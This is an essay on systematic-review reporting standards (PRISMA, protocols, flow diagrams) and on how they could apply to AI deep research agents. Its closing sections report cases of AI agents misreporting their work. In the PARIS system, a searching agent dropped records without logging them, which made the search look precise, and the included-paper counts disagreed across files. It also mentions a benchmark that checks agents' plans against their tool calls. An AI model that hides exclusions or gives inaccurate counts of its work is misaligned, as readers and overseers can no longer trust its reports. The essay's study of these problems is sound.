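# Systematic Review Reporting Standards as a Model for AI Evidence Synthesis

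## What does a systematic review have to report?

A systematic review answers a question by studying existing research. Its authors search for all the relevant studies, select among them by stated criteria, appraise each selected study for flaws, and draw a conclusion from them together. The method developed in medicine, where doctors and the writers of clinical guidelines cannot read every trial themselves, and has since spread to education, social policy and other fields. A reporting guideline lists what a review's authors must disclose: where they searched, what they found, what they left out and why, and how far they trust each study. The best known is PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic reviews and Meta-Analyses), whose current version, PRISMA 2020, appeared in 2021. AI systems now search the web and write cited reports on request, which raises the question of whether they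 should disclose their methods in the same way.

An ordinary literature review, which methodologists call a narrative review, has no methods section. An expert reads around the subject, cites what seems important and gives an opinion. The opinion may be excellent, but a reader cannot tell how the expert found the sources. A systematic review also differs from a meta-analysis, which is only the statistical step of combining results from several studies. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* (Page, Moher and colleagues, 2021) advises against using the terms interchangeably, because researchers can pool a handful of their own studies without searching for anyone else's.

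### Selective citation

House dust mites live in bedding and carpets, and their allergens can set off asthma. Doctors have long advised patients to control the mites with mattress covers, hot washing, vacuum cleaning or chemical sprays. The literature on whether this helps contains one of the clearest examples of what goes wrong in narrative reviews.

*Of mites and men* (Schmidt and Gøtzsche, 2005) examined 70 narrative reviews that gave an opinion on mite control for asthma. Of these, 63 recommended physical measures such as covers and washing. A systematic review of the same question by Cochrane, an international organisation that prepares reviews of health care, had found no effect. To see how the experts had reached the opposite view, Schmidt and Gøtzsche calculated the share of trials cited in each narrative review that had statistically significant results. They compared it with the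 share among all trials at least two years old at the time, which the review's author could have known about. *Citation bias* (Gøtzsche, 2021) reports that, of 38 of the reviews that recommended physical measures, 27 cited a selection tilted towards favourable trials, ten a neutral selection and one an unfavourable selection. The trial they cited most often had seven patients in each group and measured no clinical outcome.

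Gøtzsche co-authored the Cochrane review that served as the benchmark, so he had a stake in the result. But the comparison of reference lists depends on which trials existed and which had significant results, so it would hold even if the Cochrane conclusion were wrong. The pattern also appears in other fields. Gøtzsche describes a 2017 analysis by Duyx and colleagues that pooled 52 studies of citation across the sciences and found that articles with statistically significant results received about 1.6 times as many citations as those without. For one clot-dissolving drug in stroke, *Citation bias favoring positive clinical trials of thrombolytics for acute ischemic stroke* reports that other authors cited the positive trials more than three times as often as the neutral ones and nearly ten times as often as the negative ones.

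Informal reviewing could also miss treatments that worked. *Systematic reviews of clinical trials* (Rennie and Chalmers 2009, James Lind Library) describes a 1992 study in which Antman and colleagues compared 30 years of expert reviews and textbook chapters on heart attacks with what a running meta-analysis of the trials would have shown at each date. More than half of the experts did not recommend clot-dissolving drugs, even for specific uses, until 13 years after the trials could have shown that the drugs saved lives. The comparison does not show how much of the delay came from biased selection and how much from ignorance of the literature, though the result for patients was the same either way.

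Reformers proposed disclosure as the remedy. In 1987 Cynthia Mulrow showed that reviews in the leading general medical journals had usually ignored basic scientific principles. She and others, including the physician Tom Chalmers, called on reviewers to describe in full how they searched, which studies they included or excluded, and how they combined the results. Outsiders can check a stated search for mistakes, while they can do little with an expert's unexplained judgement. For example, the Duyx analysis of citation bias left out Gøtzsche's 1987 paper on the subject. Gøtzsche downloaded the analysis's published plan, typed one of the listed search terms into PubMed, and retrieved the missing paper. Disclosure had not prevented the mistake, but it let a reader find it quickly.

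### The stages of a review

Two systematic reviews of dust-mite control for asthma can illustrate the stages. The earlier is the Cochrane review by Gøtzsche and Johansen, *House dust mite control measures for asthma*, which van Boven, Braunstahl and colleagues (2024) set out to continue in *House dust mite allergen avoidance strategies for the treatment of allergic asthma*.

Reviewers first define the question by naming the patients, the treatment, the comparison and the outcomes that count. Here, the question is whether measures that reduce mites in the home improve symptoms, lung function or use of medication in people whose asthma reacts to dust mites, compared with a placebo or no treatment. The reviewers then write a protocol, a plan for the whole review that is fixed before the review begins. Van Boven and colleagues registered their review in PROSPERO, a public register.

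A systematic review also has to report how it searched for studies. In their Cochrane summary, Gøtzsche and Johansen report that they searched PubMed and a specialist register of airways trials, most recently in July 2011, with no restriction on language. Van Boven and colleagues had an information specialist search three databases up to 12 January 2024. They print the full query for one of them, which combines terms for mites and house dust with terms for air quality, bedding and exposure.

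A search returns records, which are database entries with a title and usually an abstract. Each record points to a report, such as a journal article, and several reports may describe a single study. Screening is the process of getting from records to studies. Van Boven and colleagues found 3,625 records. Two of them read the titles and abstracts and discarded 3,590, then read the remaining 35 articles in full and rejected 31, which left four new trials. They also applied their own, narrower criteria, which excluded anything not in English, to the 56 trials from the Cochrane review and kept 31. (Cochrane's summary gives the total as 55.) The final set was 35 trials with 2,419 patients.

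Data extraction, which means copying results out of each report, involves many choices. A trial may report patients' or doctors' ratings of symptoms, taken at the end or partway through, and given as a final score or a change from the start. Van Boven and colleagues state which of these they used for each outcome, and which group they used when a trial tested several treatments.

They then assessed risk of bias, the chance that flaws in how a trial was run had shifted its result in one direction. They judged each trial on five points: how it randomised patients, whether the staff who enrolled them could foresee the next allocation, how good the blinding was, how many results were missing, and whether outcomes were reported selectively. They rated most of the trials "unclear" because the original reports did not give enough detail.

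Synthesis combines the trials' results, commonly through a random-effects meta-analysis. Trial *i* contributes an estimated effect *y*ᵢ with variance *v*ᵢ, and the pooled effect is the weighted average Σ*w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σ*w*ᵢ, with weights *w*ᵢ = 1/(*v*ᵢ + τ²). More precise trials get more weight, and τ², the estimated variation in true effects between trials, keeps one large trial from dominating the average. Gøtzsche and Johansen's pooled risk ratio for the number of patients who improved was 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.27), so patients who tried to control mites were about as likely to improve as those who did not.

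The conclusions differ. Gøtzsche and Johansen wrote that they could not recommend chemical or physical mite control. Van Boven and colleagues divided the trials by strategy and found a risk ratio of 3.39 for treating the whole bedroom (interval 1.04 to 11.04), and a fall in symptom scores with a device that purifies the air a sleeper breathes. Each finding rests on a single small study, and van Boven and colleagues offer both as hypotheses. Because both teams disclosed their criteria and groupings, a reader can see fairly quickly why they disagree. Van Boven and colleagues also quote a note in which Cochrane's editors warn that the older review "predates current reporting standards" and that doctors should not base clinical decisions on it.

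### From QUOROM to PRISMA 2020

The first widely used guideline for reporting such work was QUOROM (Quality of Reporting of Meta-analyses), which David Moher and colleagues published in 1999. It had a checklist and a flow diagram and covered only meta-analyses of randomised trials. PRISMA replaced it in 2009 with a 27-item checklist for systematic reviews in general, whether or not they pool their results. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) reports that almost 200 journals and review organisations endorsed the 2009 version, and that more than 60,000 reports had cited it by August 2020. Even so, several items, including the full search strategy, the protocol, the risk-of-bias results and the source of funding, were missing from at least a third of the reviews sampled in at least one of four surveys of published reviews.

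*Updating guidance for reporting systematic reviews* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team made the new version. They compared 60 documents giving guidance on reporting reviews with the 2009 items. In mid-2018 they invited 220 methodologists and journal editors to take a survey, and 110 responded. Respondents could choose to keep, reword or remove each item, and they considered 12 possible new ones. Consensus required agreement from more than 66% of respondents, who reached it on keeping six items unchanged and on adopting the proposed rewording of another 15. That September, 21 people met in Edinburgh for two days and discussed every item without voting. Six drafts followed, and 15 working reviewers commented on the checklist.

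The people invited to take the survey already had close ties to the guideline: members of earlier PRISMA groups, people who had written its extensions, editors of two specialist journals, and Cochrane methodologists. Half of them did not answer, and no patients or members of the public took part. PRISMA 2020 is therefore best read as the considered opinion of experienced reviewers on what a reader needs, supported by studies of what published reviews tend to omit. At the meeting, Page and colleagues sensibly asked whether each item would help a reader judge the review's bias or relevance, or help someone repeat the review.

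The 27 items fall into seven sections.

| Section | Items | What the authors disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 1 | That the report is a systematic review |
| Abstract | 2 | A summary that follows its own 12-point checklist |
| Introduction | 3–4 | The reasons for the review and its question |
| Methods | 5–15 | Eligibility criteria; sources and dates of search; full search strategies; methods of screening, data collection and risk-of-bias assessment; outcomes and effect measures; methods of synthesis; checks for missing results and for certainty of the evidence |
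| Results | 16–22 | Numbers from search to inclusion; studies that nearly qualified, with reasons for exclusion; features, risk of bias and results of each included study; pooled results; missing results; certainty |
| Discussion | 23 | Interpretation, limitations and implications |
| Other information | 24–27 | Registration, protocol and any amendments; funding; competing interests; availability of data and code |

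Eighteen items in the PRISMA 2020 checklist concern methods and results, and only one concerns the discussion, where a narrative review makes most of its argument. Several of the 2020 changes call for authors to report steps they used to leave out. Authors now give the full search strategy for every database, register and website, whereas the 2009 version called for it for at least one database. They also state how many people screened each record, whether those people worked independently, and whether they used software. They name the studies that looked eligible but were excluded. The checklist comes with a template for a flow diagram showing how many records the authors found, removed and kept.

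### Reporting, conduct and appraisal

PRISMA lists what a systematic review should disclose. People often treat it as a mark of quality, which Page and colleagues warn against. Rules for conducting a review are separate, and Cochrane's are in the Cochrane Handbook and a set of requirements called MECIR (Methodological Expectations of Cochrane Intervention Reviews). Outsiders judge finished reviews with appraisal tools, chiefly the checklists AMSTAR 2 and ROBIS.

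If one person had screened all 3,625 dust-mite records alone and disclosed this in the report, the report would fully satisfy PRISMA on that point. The review would still break the MECIR rule that at least two people must independently decide whether each study qualifies, and an appraiser using AMSTAR 2 would mark it down. The disclosure is useful because the appraiser needs it to judge how the screening was done. Calling a review "systematic" doesn't guarantee that it was done well. Schmidt and Gøtzsche cite an assessment of 50 systematic reviews on asthma treatment and prevention that found serious or extensive flaws in 40.

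### Deep research agents and raters

A deep research agent is an AI system that takes a question, runs many searches, reads what it finds and writes a cited report. Google and OpenAI both released products called Deep Research between December 2024 and February 2025, and other companies followed. These agents use a language model with access to a search engine. The model writes a query, opens some of the results and uses what it has read to choose the next query, often for dozens of rounds, before it drafts the answer. This process includes search, selection, extraction and synthesis, but it doesn't require a protocol or written selection criteria, and most of the pages in the search results don't appear in the finished report.

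A rater is a person or a model that scores an AI's answers. Developers use the scores to compare systems and to train them. In reinforcement learning, a high score makes the model more likely to produce similar answers later. Raters commonly score answers on criteria such as whether the answer is correct, clear and complete, and whether each cited page supports the sentence that cites it.

A rater who sees only an answer and its citations cannot see what the agent left out. If an agent asked about dust mites and asthma cites eight real trials in which mattress covers seemed to help, and describes each one accurately, a rater who opens all eight links will find nothing to correct. Readers of the narrative reviews were in the same position. Schmidt and Gøtzsche could detect the slant in those reviews only because they could compare the reference lists with the 28 randomised trials that the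 Cochrane review then contained.

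## What does a protocol written before the search prevent?

Readers can detect a slanted selection from a full list of the dust-mite trials, but they need the protocol to tell whether the reviewers chose their question and criteria before or after seeing the trials' results. If the reviewers publish the protocol, anyone can compare it with the finished review.

### Cochrane protocols and PROSPERO

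A Cochrane protocol can be up to 6,000 words long, half the limit for a finished review. Cumpston, Lasserson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chapter III* of the Cochrane Handbook that the protocol gives the background to the question and the criteria a study must meet. It lists every source the review authors will search, with a complete search strategy for at least one database. It describes how they will collect data, assess risk of bias and combine results. They write the methods in the future tense, and as though they will find enough studies for every planned analysis, even if they doubt it.

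Cochrane then sends the protocol out for peer review. The reviewers may include a methodologist, an information specialist who examines the search, two or three experts on the subject, and a patient or carer with experience of the condition. Editors assess the methods against Cochrane's *Methods peer review checklist*, which authors can consult before they submit. Authors get at most one round of major revision and one of minor. The acceptance rate for protocols in 2025 was 78%, according to Cochrane's *Check your work meets our standards*. Cochrane tells authors they can begin the review once it has published the protocol.

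Most systematic reviews are not Cochrane reviews, and their authors commonly register them instead in PROSPERO, a free register that opened in 2011. The University of York (2025) put its size at more than 325,000 records. Authors fill in a form with the main elements of their plan, and PROSPERO permanently keeps the entry and any dated amendments. It does not peer-review the plan. Page and colleagues distinguish a register entry from a protocol, which is longer and more detailed, and recommend making both public, but many authors publish only the entry. Booth, Mitchell and colleagues (2020), who assessed the extent to which PROSPERO records meet the standard for protocols, note that many registrations are the only available source on what the reviewers planned.

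These entries can be too vague to constrain anyone. *Registration of systematic reviews in PROSPERO* checked 150 entries from 2017 for five details of the primary outcome (the result meant to matter most), including the measurement scale, the statistic and the time point. Only nine entries gave all five, and 44 named only the general domain. If a dust-mite review registered "asthma symptoms" as its outcome, the authors could later choose any symptom scale and any time point in the trials without departing from their entry.

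### Choosing after seeing the results

Suppose mattress covers have no effect on asthma, and a team of reviewers reads all the trials before settling on a method. They could judge the covers by symptoms, lung function or use of medication. They could take early or late measurements, include all trials or only those since 2000, and accept or reject papers in languages other than English. These choices allow 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 analyses. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, each analysis has a 2.5% chance of favouring the covers by luck. If the analyses were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.975²⁴, or about 46%. The analyses share many patients, so the true chance is lower, but still higher than 2.5%.

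The finished review would present one of the 24 analyses, probably with a respectable reason for choosing it. A reviewer who already believes in mattress covers may read the trials and sincerely decide that the outcome that improved is also the one that matters most to patients. If the team had published a protocol naming the outcome, time point, date range and languages, readers could see that the team had departed from it.

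A protocol gives weaker protection in a systematic review than in a new trial. Trials in a review have often already been published, and an expert who writes the protocol may know their results. Cumpston and colleagues therefore need the word "fully" when they describe the protocol as a record made "before results of the studies are fully known". An expert who remembers that covers did well on one symptom scale can write that scale into the protocol, and the finished review would still match its plan perfectly. Cochrane's peer reviewers can question the choice, but nobody is assigned to do so for a PROSPERO entry.

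### Comparing protocols with finished reviews

*Bias Due to Changes in Specified Outcomes during the Systematic Review Process* (Kirkham, Altman and Williamson, 2010) compared 288 new Cochrane reviews from 2006 and 2007 with their protocols. In 64 of the reviews (22%), the authors had added, dropped or changed the importance of at least one outcome, and only four of those 64 explained why.

In 48 reviews the change affected a primary outcome, so Kirkham and colleagues wrote to the lead authors to ask why. Twenty-eight could give a reason. Seven said that editors or peer reviewers had recommended the change, and another seven had recognised the outcome's importance before reading the trial results. In eight reviews, the authors made the change after they knew the results and did not acknowledge it in the review. Eight may be an undercount, since authors with an awkward reason could choose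 not to reply.

Kirkham and colleagues also tested whether the changes to outcomes were associated with favourable results. Of the 26 analysed outcomes that authors had added or promoted, 14 (54%) significantly favoured the treatment, compared with 67 of the 206 unchanged outcomes (33%). The ratio of these rates is 1.66 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.49), as one would expect if some authors had chosen outcomes by their results. But 26 is a small number, and it includes outcomes from protocols that had never ranked their outcomes. Authors also did not seem to demote outcomes for disappointing results, since demoted outcomes were about as likely to be significant as unchanged ones.

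Later studies have not settled the matter. Tricco, Cogo and colleagues (2016), in *A third of systematic reviews changed or did not specify the primary outcome*, compared 96 reviews from outside Cochrane with their PROSPERO entries. The primary outcome differed in 31 (32%), and one review gave a reason. Reviewers were 2.14 times as likely to have added or promoted an outcome when its result was favourable and significant, but the interval runs from 0.53 to 8.63. The study was too small to tell whether there was no bias or a great deal. Cochrane's *Bias due to selective inclusion and reporting of outcomes and analyses* (2014) pooled two earlier studies and found a ratio of 1.43 (interval 0.71 to 2.85), which is also uncertain.

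For each review's plan, Tricco and colleagues used the last version of the PROSPERO entry from before the authors marked the review as complete. If authors had quietly edited the entry after seeing some results, their review would still have counted as faithful to its plan.

Three other studies used larger samples or broader definitions of a change from the protocol. Shah, Egan and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome reporting bias in Cochrane systematic reviews*, sampled 350 reviews from across Cochrane's subject groups. Koensgen, Rombey and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of non-Cochrane systematic reviews and their published protocols*, looked at every part of the methods in 80 reviews. Siebert (2023), in *Assessing the magnitude of changes from protocol to publication*, compared 97 Cochrane reviews with 97 non-Cochrane reviews, all from 2018, and counted changes to the patients, treatment,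 comparison, outcomes or types of study.

| Study | Reviews | Kind of change counted | Reviews with a change | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirkham and colleagues | 288 Cochrane | Any outcome | 22% | 6% of changed reviews gave a reason |
| Shah and colleagues | 350 Cochrane | Any outcome | 43% | No separate figure |
| Siebert | 97 Cochrane | Main elements of the question | 55% | 57% of changes |
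| Siebert | 97 other | Main elements of the question | 67% | 4% of changes |
| Tricco and colleagues | 96 other | Primary outcome | 32% | One review gave a reason |
| Koensgen and colleagues | 80 other | Any part of the methods | 92.5% | 10% of differences |

The share of reviews with a change depends heavily on what the researchers counted, so the rows do not show a trend. Shah and colleagues classed 35 of their 150 changed reviews as high-risk, mainly because the authors had altered outcomes after learning the results. But that figure partly reflects whether reviews explained their changes. If a team dropped an outcome because the trials had not reported it properly, Shah and colleagues rated the risk as low when the review said so and as high when they had to ask the authors. They did not test whether the changes favoured significant results.

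Siebert's comparison is the most useful for judging what a protocol achieves. The two groups of reviews departed from their plans at fairly similar rates, and the difference between 55% and 67% could be chance. But Cochrane authors were much more likely to disclose major changes, such as adding or removing a primary outcome. They left 10 of 35 unreported, while the other authors left 44 of 46 unreported. Cochrane has required authors to report such changes since 2008, and its editors have checked that new reviews do so since 2013. Cochrane teams may also be more careful in general, but Kirkham and colleagues found a low rate of explanation in 2006–07, which suggests that the checks made a difference.

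A protocol makes changes to a review's plan detectable, but on its own it does not prevent them, and often nobody checks. *Methodological Rigor and Integrity of Systematic Reviews and Meta‐Analyses From Nursing‐Affiliated Institutions*, a study of 38 reviews from North Africa, found 19 that claimed a PROSPERO registration. Only three teams had updated their entries after progress or changes. Another team's review was published even though it gave the registration details of a different review, by researchers in another country.

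Dropping a planned outcome without saying so can matter as much as adding one, particularly when the outcome concerns harm. *Over a third of systematic reviews did not fully report the adverse events outcome* is the title and main finding of one study of PROSPERO reviews, all of which had listed such an outcome in advance. Someone who read only the finished reviews might assume that the reviewers had never planned to look for adverse events.

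### Research plans shown by AI products

Some deep research agents also write a plan before they search. At its launch, Google's Deep Research drew up a multi-step plan that the user could revise or approve before the search began. This lets the user correct a misunderstanding early, but a plan would have to meet several further conditions to serve as a protocol.

A protocol for an agent would have to be specific enough that the agent could break it. "Look for studies on mattress covers and asthma" allows almost any search and any answer, whereas "include only randomised trials, and judge the covers by use of medication" rules out other study designs and outcomes. The software around the agent, not the agent itself, would have to record when the protocol was written, keep that version unaltered and save each later version separately. The final report would have to list any departures from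 the protocol. Page and colleagues ask human reviewers to state each amendment, the reason for it and the stage at which they made it, and an agent could do the same.

The time stamp matters because a protocol can be written late. *Phasic Arterial Mechanics and Ventriculo-Arterial Dyssynchrony in Heart Failure* registered its protocol after collecting its data but before calculating the first pooled result. The paper discloses this, so readers can give the protocol less weight. An agent that writes its plan after a few exploratory searches is in a similar position. Even a plan written before the first search may reflect results that the model learned in training, much as a human expert's plan may reflect well-known trials.

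In Kirkham and colleagues' sample, the median gap between protocol and review was two years, so a team would be unlikely to start again because it disliked the answer. A deep research agent can finish in minutes. A user who wants a favourable report on mattress covers can edit the plan and run it again, perhaps ten times, and pass on only the version that suits. Because each report would match its own plan, a register of AI research plans would need to include the abandoned runs for readers to know about them.

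It is at least possible to check by machine whether an agent followed its plan. An agent acts through tool calls, which are instructions to other software to run a search or open a page, and the software can record every one. SPADE-Bench, a test for AI agents, compares the plan that an agent declares with the tool calls it then makes. The test applies pressure to the agents and simulates the tools, so the rate of departures in ordinary research, with a real search engine, could be quite different. The comparison also covers only part of what a protocol governs. An agent could run every search it had planned, open every page, and then leave the planned outcome out of its report. Tool calls would not reveal this, and a reader would have to compare the plan with the report itself. (Whether agents describe their finished work truthfully is a separate problem.)

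### Searches that adapt

One objection to a fixed protocol is that good researchers change course as they learn. The first few papers on dust mites may use a technical term that the searcher did not know, or cite an important trial that no planned query would have found. Deep research agents are designed to adapt their searches in this way. An agent limited to its first list of queries would probably do worse research, although adaptive searching can also steer an agent towards one side of a question.

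Systematic reviewers have the same difficulty, and their rules allow for it. *COSMOS-E*, a guide to reviews of the causes of disease, describes writing a protocol as an iterative process that may include trial searches. It lets reviewers adapt the plan to the number and type of studies available, but warns against changing it because of the studies' results. *Establishing a Minimum Dataset for Prospective Registration of Systematic Reviews* gives an example of a harmless change, dropping a planned outcome because none of the trials measured it. Many departures are even more innocent. Among 129 registered reviews of a light-based therapy, *Adherence to Protocol Registration Among Systematic Reviews on Photobiomodulation* found 29 with discrepancies. In 14 of these, the reviewers had added databases to the search, and only six reviews had major departures.

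Reporting such changes takes little space. *Neurophysiological and Psychophysical Biomarkers for Predicting Spinal Cord Stimulation Treatment Response* lists seven departures from its protocol in a single paragraph. For example, the review added a psychology database and used Google Scholar only to follow citations, because it does not support reproducible searches. The review also abandoned a planned meta-analysis that proved infeasible.

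An agent may change its queries dozens of times in one task, and explaining every change would make the few that matter hard to find. It would make more sense to fix the question, the selection criteria and the main outcome in the plan, and let the queries vary while an automatic log records them. The agent would then have to explain only changes that could alter which studies count or how it judges them. On this point, AI research could be easier to check than human research. Kirkham and colleagues had to ask authors what they had known when they changed a primary outcome, and for 20 of the 48 reviews they never learned the reason for the change. An agent's log could show which pages it had opened before it made such a change.

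## Can an AI answer account for every source it considered and dropped?

A log of everything an agent searched for and opened can run to hundreds of entries, and few people will read it. Systematic reviewers condense the same kind of information into the PRISMA flow diagram. An AI system could show one below its answer, and a few products already do.

### The boxes of the flow diagram

The left-hand column of PRISMA's two-column template is for databases and trial registers. Reviewers enter how many records they found there and how many they removed before screening because they were duplicates, because software marked them as ineligible, or for other reasons. They then enter how many records they screened by title and abstract and how many they excluded. For the remaining records, they enter how many full reports they sought, how many they couldn't obtain, how many they assessed, and how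 many they excluded for each reason. The last box is for the number of studies in the review and, separately, the number of reports that describe them.

The right-hand column covers websites, organisations and citation searching, which means checking the references in known papers or finding later papers that cite them. It has no screening box between records found and reports sought. Rethlefsen and Page (2022), in *PRISMA 2020 and PRISMA-S*, explain that under the 2009 version many authors counted only the records from these sources that had met their criteria. A review might list five studies from websites without stating whether the reviewers had looked at six pages or 600. With the new template, reviewers are meant to count every record from each source, although Rethlefsen and Page accept that those who cannot should report what they can.

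Under a footnote to the PRISMA 2020 flow diagram, reviewers who used automation tools should report how many records a human excluded and how many the tools excluded. This helps when people and software share the screening. In an AI search, software makes nearly all the exclusions, so dividing them by cause would be more useful: a cut-off in a ranked list, a filter for duplicates, a model's reading of an abstract, or its reading of a whole paper. Readers could then see how often the model had read a paper's evidence before rejecting it.

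### What the sums reveal

*Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (Song, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on trials that change patients' odds of getting each treatment as results come in. Its diagram has only the left-hand column.

| Step | Number | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Records from six databases | 774 | 774 |
| Duplicates removed | 324 | 450 |
| Excluded on title and abstract | 389 | 61 |
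| Full text not obtained | 1 | 60 |
| Excluded after assessment of the full text | 24 | 36 |

Readers can also check that the records from the six databases (133, 278, 71, 110, 104 and 78) add up to 774. They can do the same for the 24 papers excluded at the end, of which six had the wrong kind of design, five had no original evidence on statistical inference, four were duplicates or gave too little information, and nine were outside the review's scope.

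Such sums expose missing records. *PRISMA 2020 flow diagram for new systematic reviews*, a completed template on Springer Nature's website, starts with 268 records and subtracts 54 duplicates, which leaves 214. It then lists 209 records as screened and none as removed for other reasons. A typing error may explain the five missing records, but a reader can find the gap in seconds and ask about it. The sums also show when a diagram has mixed up reports and studies. Rethlefsen and Page have seen diagrams that list 50 reports assessed, 40 excluded and eight studies included. The two missing reports are usually second papers on studies already in the review, which is why the 2020 template counts studies and reports separately.

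The sums still add up when a paper is wrongly excluded, because the paper is just counted in a different box. One person did most of the screening for Song and colleagues, and consulted a colleague when unsure. After screening had begun, the team also decided to accept only peer-reviewed work. They disclose both facts in the text, but a reader could not learn either from the numbers. The sums also cannot show whether the six databases held all the relevant papers.

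Numbers that add up in a flow diagram do not show that anyone counted the papers. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for controlling AI agents, has a diagram that balances at every step, including the nine papers excluded after full reading. The survey team did not keep individual records for that stage, so they can give only categories of exclusion, and nobody else can find out which nine papers they were. *A Protocol for Evaluating the Accessibility of AI-Generated Educational Materials* (2026) reports 33 included studies but leaves the earlier boxes as "[n]", with a note that the numbers must come from a new run of the searches and should never be estimated. Leaving the boxes blank is more honest than inventing figures, since any author or language model could choose numbers that end at 33.

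Human reviewers have often filled in these diagrams badly. *Quality of flow diagram in systematic review and/or meta-analysis* examined 78 diagrams from before the 2020 template. Of these, 12% omitted the total number of articles found, 73% omitted the number from each database, and 45% omitted the reasons for excluding full texts. *Do health technology assessments comply with QUOROM diagram guidance?* found that fewer than half of an earlier set of diagrams let a reader follow the process from a known number of citations to a known number of studies. Software that counts reliably could therefore do better than many human reviewers have, particularly if readers could click on a box to see the papers in it. *PRISMA2020* describes a tool for making such interactive diagrams.

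### The same boxes in an AI search

AI web search usually involves two kinds of tool call. AWS's *Web Search*, for example, has a Search operation, which returns titles, addresses and snippets (short extracts), and a Fetch operation, which retrieves a page. Most of PRISMA's boxes correspond to one of these two kinds of call. Suppose someone asks an agent whether mattress covers help people with asthma, and the agent runs 12 queries that return ten results each.

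| PRISMA box | Counterpart in an AI search | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Records identified | Results returned, over all queries | 120 |
| Duplicates removed | Repeats of results from earlier queries | 45 |
| Records screened | Titles and snippets the model saw | 75 |
| Records excluded | Results the agent never tried to open | 60 |
| Reports sought | Pages the agent tried to open | 15 |
| Reports not retrieved | Pages that failed to load or required payment | 2 |
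| Reports assessed | Pages the agent opened | 13 |
| Reports excluded | Pages it opened but did not use | 5 |
| Studies included | Pages it used | 8 |

If the eight pages all describe trials in which covers seemed to help, the table at least shows a rater that the agent saw another 60 results and never tried to open them. The rater would still need a list of those 60 results to see whether they included the unfavourable trials.

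Software can count most of these events without asking the model, though developers do not always have access to the figures. OpenAI's documentation describes a response that lists the addresses the model cited. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Key Findings for OpenAI Web Search, Raw* reports that, in a small set of tests on older models, a different OpenAI interface, the Responses API, returned every address the model had consulted. The same project found no such list in the Chat Completions interface, so a developer using that interface could count the pages cited but not the pages dropped.

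The number of pages used is harder to establish. A log can record that an agent opened a page, but not whether the page affected the answer. Human reviewers explicitly decide to include a study, and PRISMA requires them to cite every study they include. An agent may take an idea from a page without citing it, or cite a page after seeing only a snippet. One remedy is to make the agent record a decision and a reason for each page it opens.

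The box for records identified also means something different when an agent searches the web. A database search for "mites AND asthma" returns every record that contains both words, so the total is the number of matching records in the database. A web search engine ranks pages by likely relevance, and the number of results the agent receives depends mostly on a software setting. Rethlefsen and Page note that Google and Google Scholar show at most 1,000 results for any search, whatever total they display. They advise reviewers to report how many results they planned to look at, or the true number if it is smaller. An agent could likewise report that it looked at the top ten results for each of 12 queries. Readers would then know how many results it looked at, but not what the lower-ranked results contained.

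Snippets are often shorter than abstracts and may leave out a trial's result. A diagram that counts a page as "assessed" when the model saw two sentences of it would overstate how much the model read. In *Deep Research sourcing unrelated random Ads*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user whose research run had cited shopping pages asked for a log of the agent's access to each file, with four levels: listed only, metadata only, partial text and full text. The same levels would suit a flow diagram for web pages.

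A single trial of mattress covers may also produce a preprint, a journal article, a university press release and three news stories. Page and colleagues treat records as duplicates only if they refer to the same report, so these would count as separate reports of one study. An agent that removes duplicates by web address would correctly keep them all, but it might then present them to the user as six sources that agree. To count studies, it has to identify which pages describe the same patients. Trial registration numbers make this possible for many medical trials, but most web pages have nothing equivalent.

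Finally, a model may remember relevant papers from its training. If it recalls the title of the Cochrane review on dust mites and searches for it, the page fits in the right-hand column, much like a paper a colleague recommended. But if it writes the review's conclusion from memory, there is no query or page to count. A flow diagram can account for the sources that passed through the agent's tools, but not for everything that shaped its answer.

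### PARIS

*PARIS* (Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually frank account of how these counts work in practice. The PARIS system produces literature reviews using a "conductor" model that directs 15 specialised agents. They all run in Claude Code, a program in which Anthropic's Claude models can run commands and edit files. One agent turns the question into concepts, another searches, a third (the curator) scores each record from 0 to 10 with a one-sentence reason, and others analyse the papers, write the draft and review it. The agents communicate only through files in a shared folder, and before each step the conductor checks that the previous agent's file exists and has the right form. The writing agent may cite only papers in the final dataset. The system stops at three checkpoints for a human to decide on borderline papers, on whether the collection is good enough, and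 on the outline.

Run 1 reviewed research on AI chatbots and university students' learning. It searched in two rounds, and the figures Cruz and colleagues give for each round add up to the totals in the diagram.

| | First round | Second round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified | 240 | 248 | 488 |
| Duplicates | 48 | 52 | 100 |
| Screened | 192 | 196 | 388 |
| Excluded on title and abstract | 86 | 152 | 238 |
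| Assessed for eligibility | 106 | 44 | 150 |
| Excluded | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Included | 76 | 24 | 100 |

The run's diagram would have added up even if the run had stopped after the first round, but that round was not a good search. Each query to OpenAlex, an open index of research papers, had between 18,336 and 94,521 hits, but the agent took only the first page of results because the run's template specified about 200 papers. The collection had one paper from before 2023 and none on older kinds of chatbot. Another agent noticed this, the researcher chose to search again, and the number of papers from before 2023 rose to 19.

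The diagram also left out the boxes for reports sought and reports not retrieved, which matter here because PRISMA uses "assessed for eligibility" for full reports. PARIS had the full text of only 56 of the 100 studies it included, so at least 44 of the 150 papers in its "assessed for eligibility" box were judged on less than the full text.

At the checkpoint for borderline papers, the researcher told the conductor to include what could be included and exclude the rest, and in the second round told it to decide for itself. The conductor wrote its own rule, then included 25 of the 72 borderline papers and excluded the other 47. It departed from the curator's recommendation in 15 cases. The files record the delegation and the reasons, but the system treats a delegated decision the same as a human one. Under PRISMA's footnote, the diagram would have to count those 47 exclusions as automated,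 even though the step was designed for human judgement. Cruz and colleagues propose recording who decided and requiring an approval file written by a person.

Run 2, on the use of AI in systematic reviews, went worse. The searching agent read web pages that its tool had cut short, so it captured only the first five or six results of most OpenAlex queries. It discarded off-topic records without logging them, and stored one-sentence paraphrases in place of abstracts. The curator then worked from the paraphrases. The count left out the discarded records, so a reader who saw only the diagram might have thought the search was precise. The run seemed to include 94% of what it screened, compared with 26% in Run 1.

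The number of included papers also differed between files. It was 114 in the curator's summary, 117 in its table of topics, 125 in its log of individual decisions, and 123 in the dataset that all later agents used. Two accepted papers were missing from the dataset. An AI reviewer whose instructions included checking the counts did not notice.

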